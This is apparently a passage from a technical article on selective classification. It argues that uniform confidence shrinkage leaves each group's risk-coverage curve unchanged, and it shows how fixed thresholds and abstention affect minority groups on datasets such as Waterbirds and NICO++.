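For harmless comments about white people, extra weight lowered the average predicted probability of toxicity from 0.214 to 0.129, but confident errors, those that pass a strict threshold, became about 20 times as common. None of the three losses penalizes confidence, so the study does not show what label smoothing or focal loss would do.

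### Why uniform shrinkage changes no group's curve

Uniform shrinkage cannot improve any of these results if the user resets the threshold. Let $s(x)$ be the original confidence and $g(s(x))$ the new one, where $g$ is strictly increasing and the predictions stay the same. Then

$$g(s(x)) \geq g(\tau) \iff s(x) \geq \tau$$

At the threshold $g(\tau)$, the new model therefore answers the same images as the old model did at $\tau$, and gives the same answers. Each group's coverage and risk are the same for both models. This holds for every $\tau$, so each group's risk-coverage curve is unchanged.

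The function has to be strictly increasing because ties lose information. Rabanser and Papernot give the example of histogram binning, a calibration method that assigns one confidence value to all predictions in an interval. Choosing among tied predictions is then effectively random. The proof applies exactly to temperature scaling with two classes, but only approximately with more than two.

The proof does not cover retraining with a confidence penalty, which can change both the predictions and their ranking by confidence. This can be harmful, as in ImageNet experiments by Xia and colleagues, where label smoothing reduced coverage to almost zero at 1% risk. It could also help a minority group, but a better result at one fixed threshold does not establish that.

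### Thresholds fixed in advance

People often choose a threshold without looking at a model's risk-coverage curve. For example, if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an abstention, it makes sense to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 90%. A hospital might therefore set the threshold at 0.90 and keep it when it replaces the model. If the new model is less confident, it will abstain more often, even if the lower confidence comes from uniform shrinkage.

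In the earlier two-class example with a moderate shortcut, smoothing helps at a threshold of 0.90 only because that threshold is too low for the standard network. The smoothed network makes its minority error at a confidence of 0.74, so it abstains, while the standard network makes its error at 0.986 and does not. With a threshold of 0.99, the standard network would abstain on that error too and still give its correct majority answers, which have a confidence above 0.999.

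When the shortcut dominates, smoothing does not provide this benefit at a threshold of 0.90, because the smoothed network makes its error with 0.93 confidence. Its correct majority answers have 0.95 confidence, so a threshold of 0.94 would separate the two in this simplified example. In a real dataset, confidence varies between images, so with such a narrow gap, many errors would fall above the threshold and many correct answers below it.

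We add that variation by letting the logit gaps in each group follow a normal distribution. The means come from the earlier example, and the standard deviation is 1 for the smoothed networks and 4 for the standard network, whose logits are four times as large. The last row uses the earlier case in which smoothing also made the network rely less on the shortcut. The third column gives the share of all minority images that the network answers wrongly at a threshold of 0.90. The fourth column gives the same share when each network's threshold is set so that it answers 90% of majority images.

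| Network | Majority images answered at 0.90 | Minority images answered wrongly at 0.90 | Minority images answered wrongly at equal majority coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, moderate shortcut | 99% | 70% | 27% |
| Smoothed, moderate shortcut | 77% | 13% | 27% |
| Smoothed, strong shortcut | 77% | 68% | 84% |
| Smoothed, less reliance on the shortcut | 77% | 3% | 8% |

At the fixed threshold, smoothing seems to prevent most of the wrong answers on minority images, but it also raises abstention on majority images from 1% to 23%. When both networks answer the same share of majority images, their results are identical. Only the network in the last row is better at identifying which predictions to reject, because its features have changed.

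Shrinking all margins by the same factor can also harm a group if the confidence threshold stays fixed. In the first row of the table of margins, accuracy was 40.1% at full coverage and 31.8% at a confidence threshold of 0.88. If a temperature of 2 halves all the margins and the threshold stays the same, accuracy among answers falls to 23.4%. The model gives wrong answers on fewer of the group's images, 4% instead of 23%, because it answers only 5% of the group's images.

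Resetting the threshold to reach a certain coverage is easy because it requires only unlabeled images. Limiting the risk requires labeled images, and limiting it for a minority group requires enough labeled images from that group. In the Waterbirds training mix, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a model could get all of them wrong and still meet a 2% limit on average risk.

Shrinkage has one practical advantage that resetting the threshold does not always provide. If a system rounds confidence to three decimals, the standard network with the strong shortcut gives 1.000 for both its minority errors and its correct majority answers, so no threshold can separate them. Lowering the confidences before rounding preserves some of the difference, though storing the logits would too.

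### Abstaining on correct minority answers

A model that is less confident on minority images will also withhold more correct answers on them. Sahoo and colleagues tested models on Waterbirds, using species names as descriptions and a target coverage of 80%. The share of images answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-answered group than overall. Confidence was lower on birds with mismatched backgrounds even when the prediction was right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Measuring risk only among answered images would miss the correct answers withheld.

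Sahoo and colleagues narrowed the coverage gap on Waterbirds to between 4 and 6 points by ranking images on their largest logit instead of the difference between the two logits. However, overall risk rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, and worst-group risk did not clearly change. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 object categories in six contexts, the same change in ranking raised the highest risk in any context by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

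They therefore compared each score with a baseline made by mixing random noise into the original ranking. Noise also evens out coverage across groups, but it causes more errors among the answers. The largest logit beat this baseline on Waterbirds, but on NICO++, adding noise could have produced a coverage gap and a risk at least as low for one of the three models. A confidence penalty can blur the ranking in a similar way, so more equal coverage after such training would be convincing only if risk were lower than with added noise at the same coverage gap.
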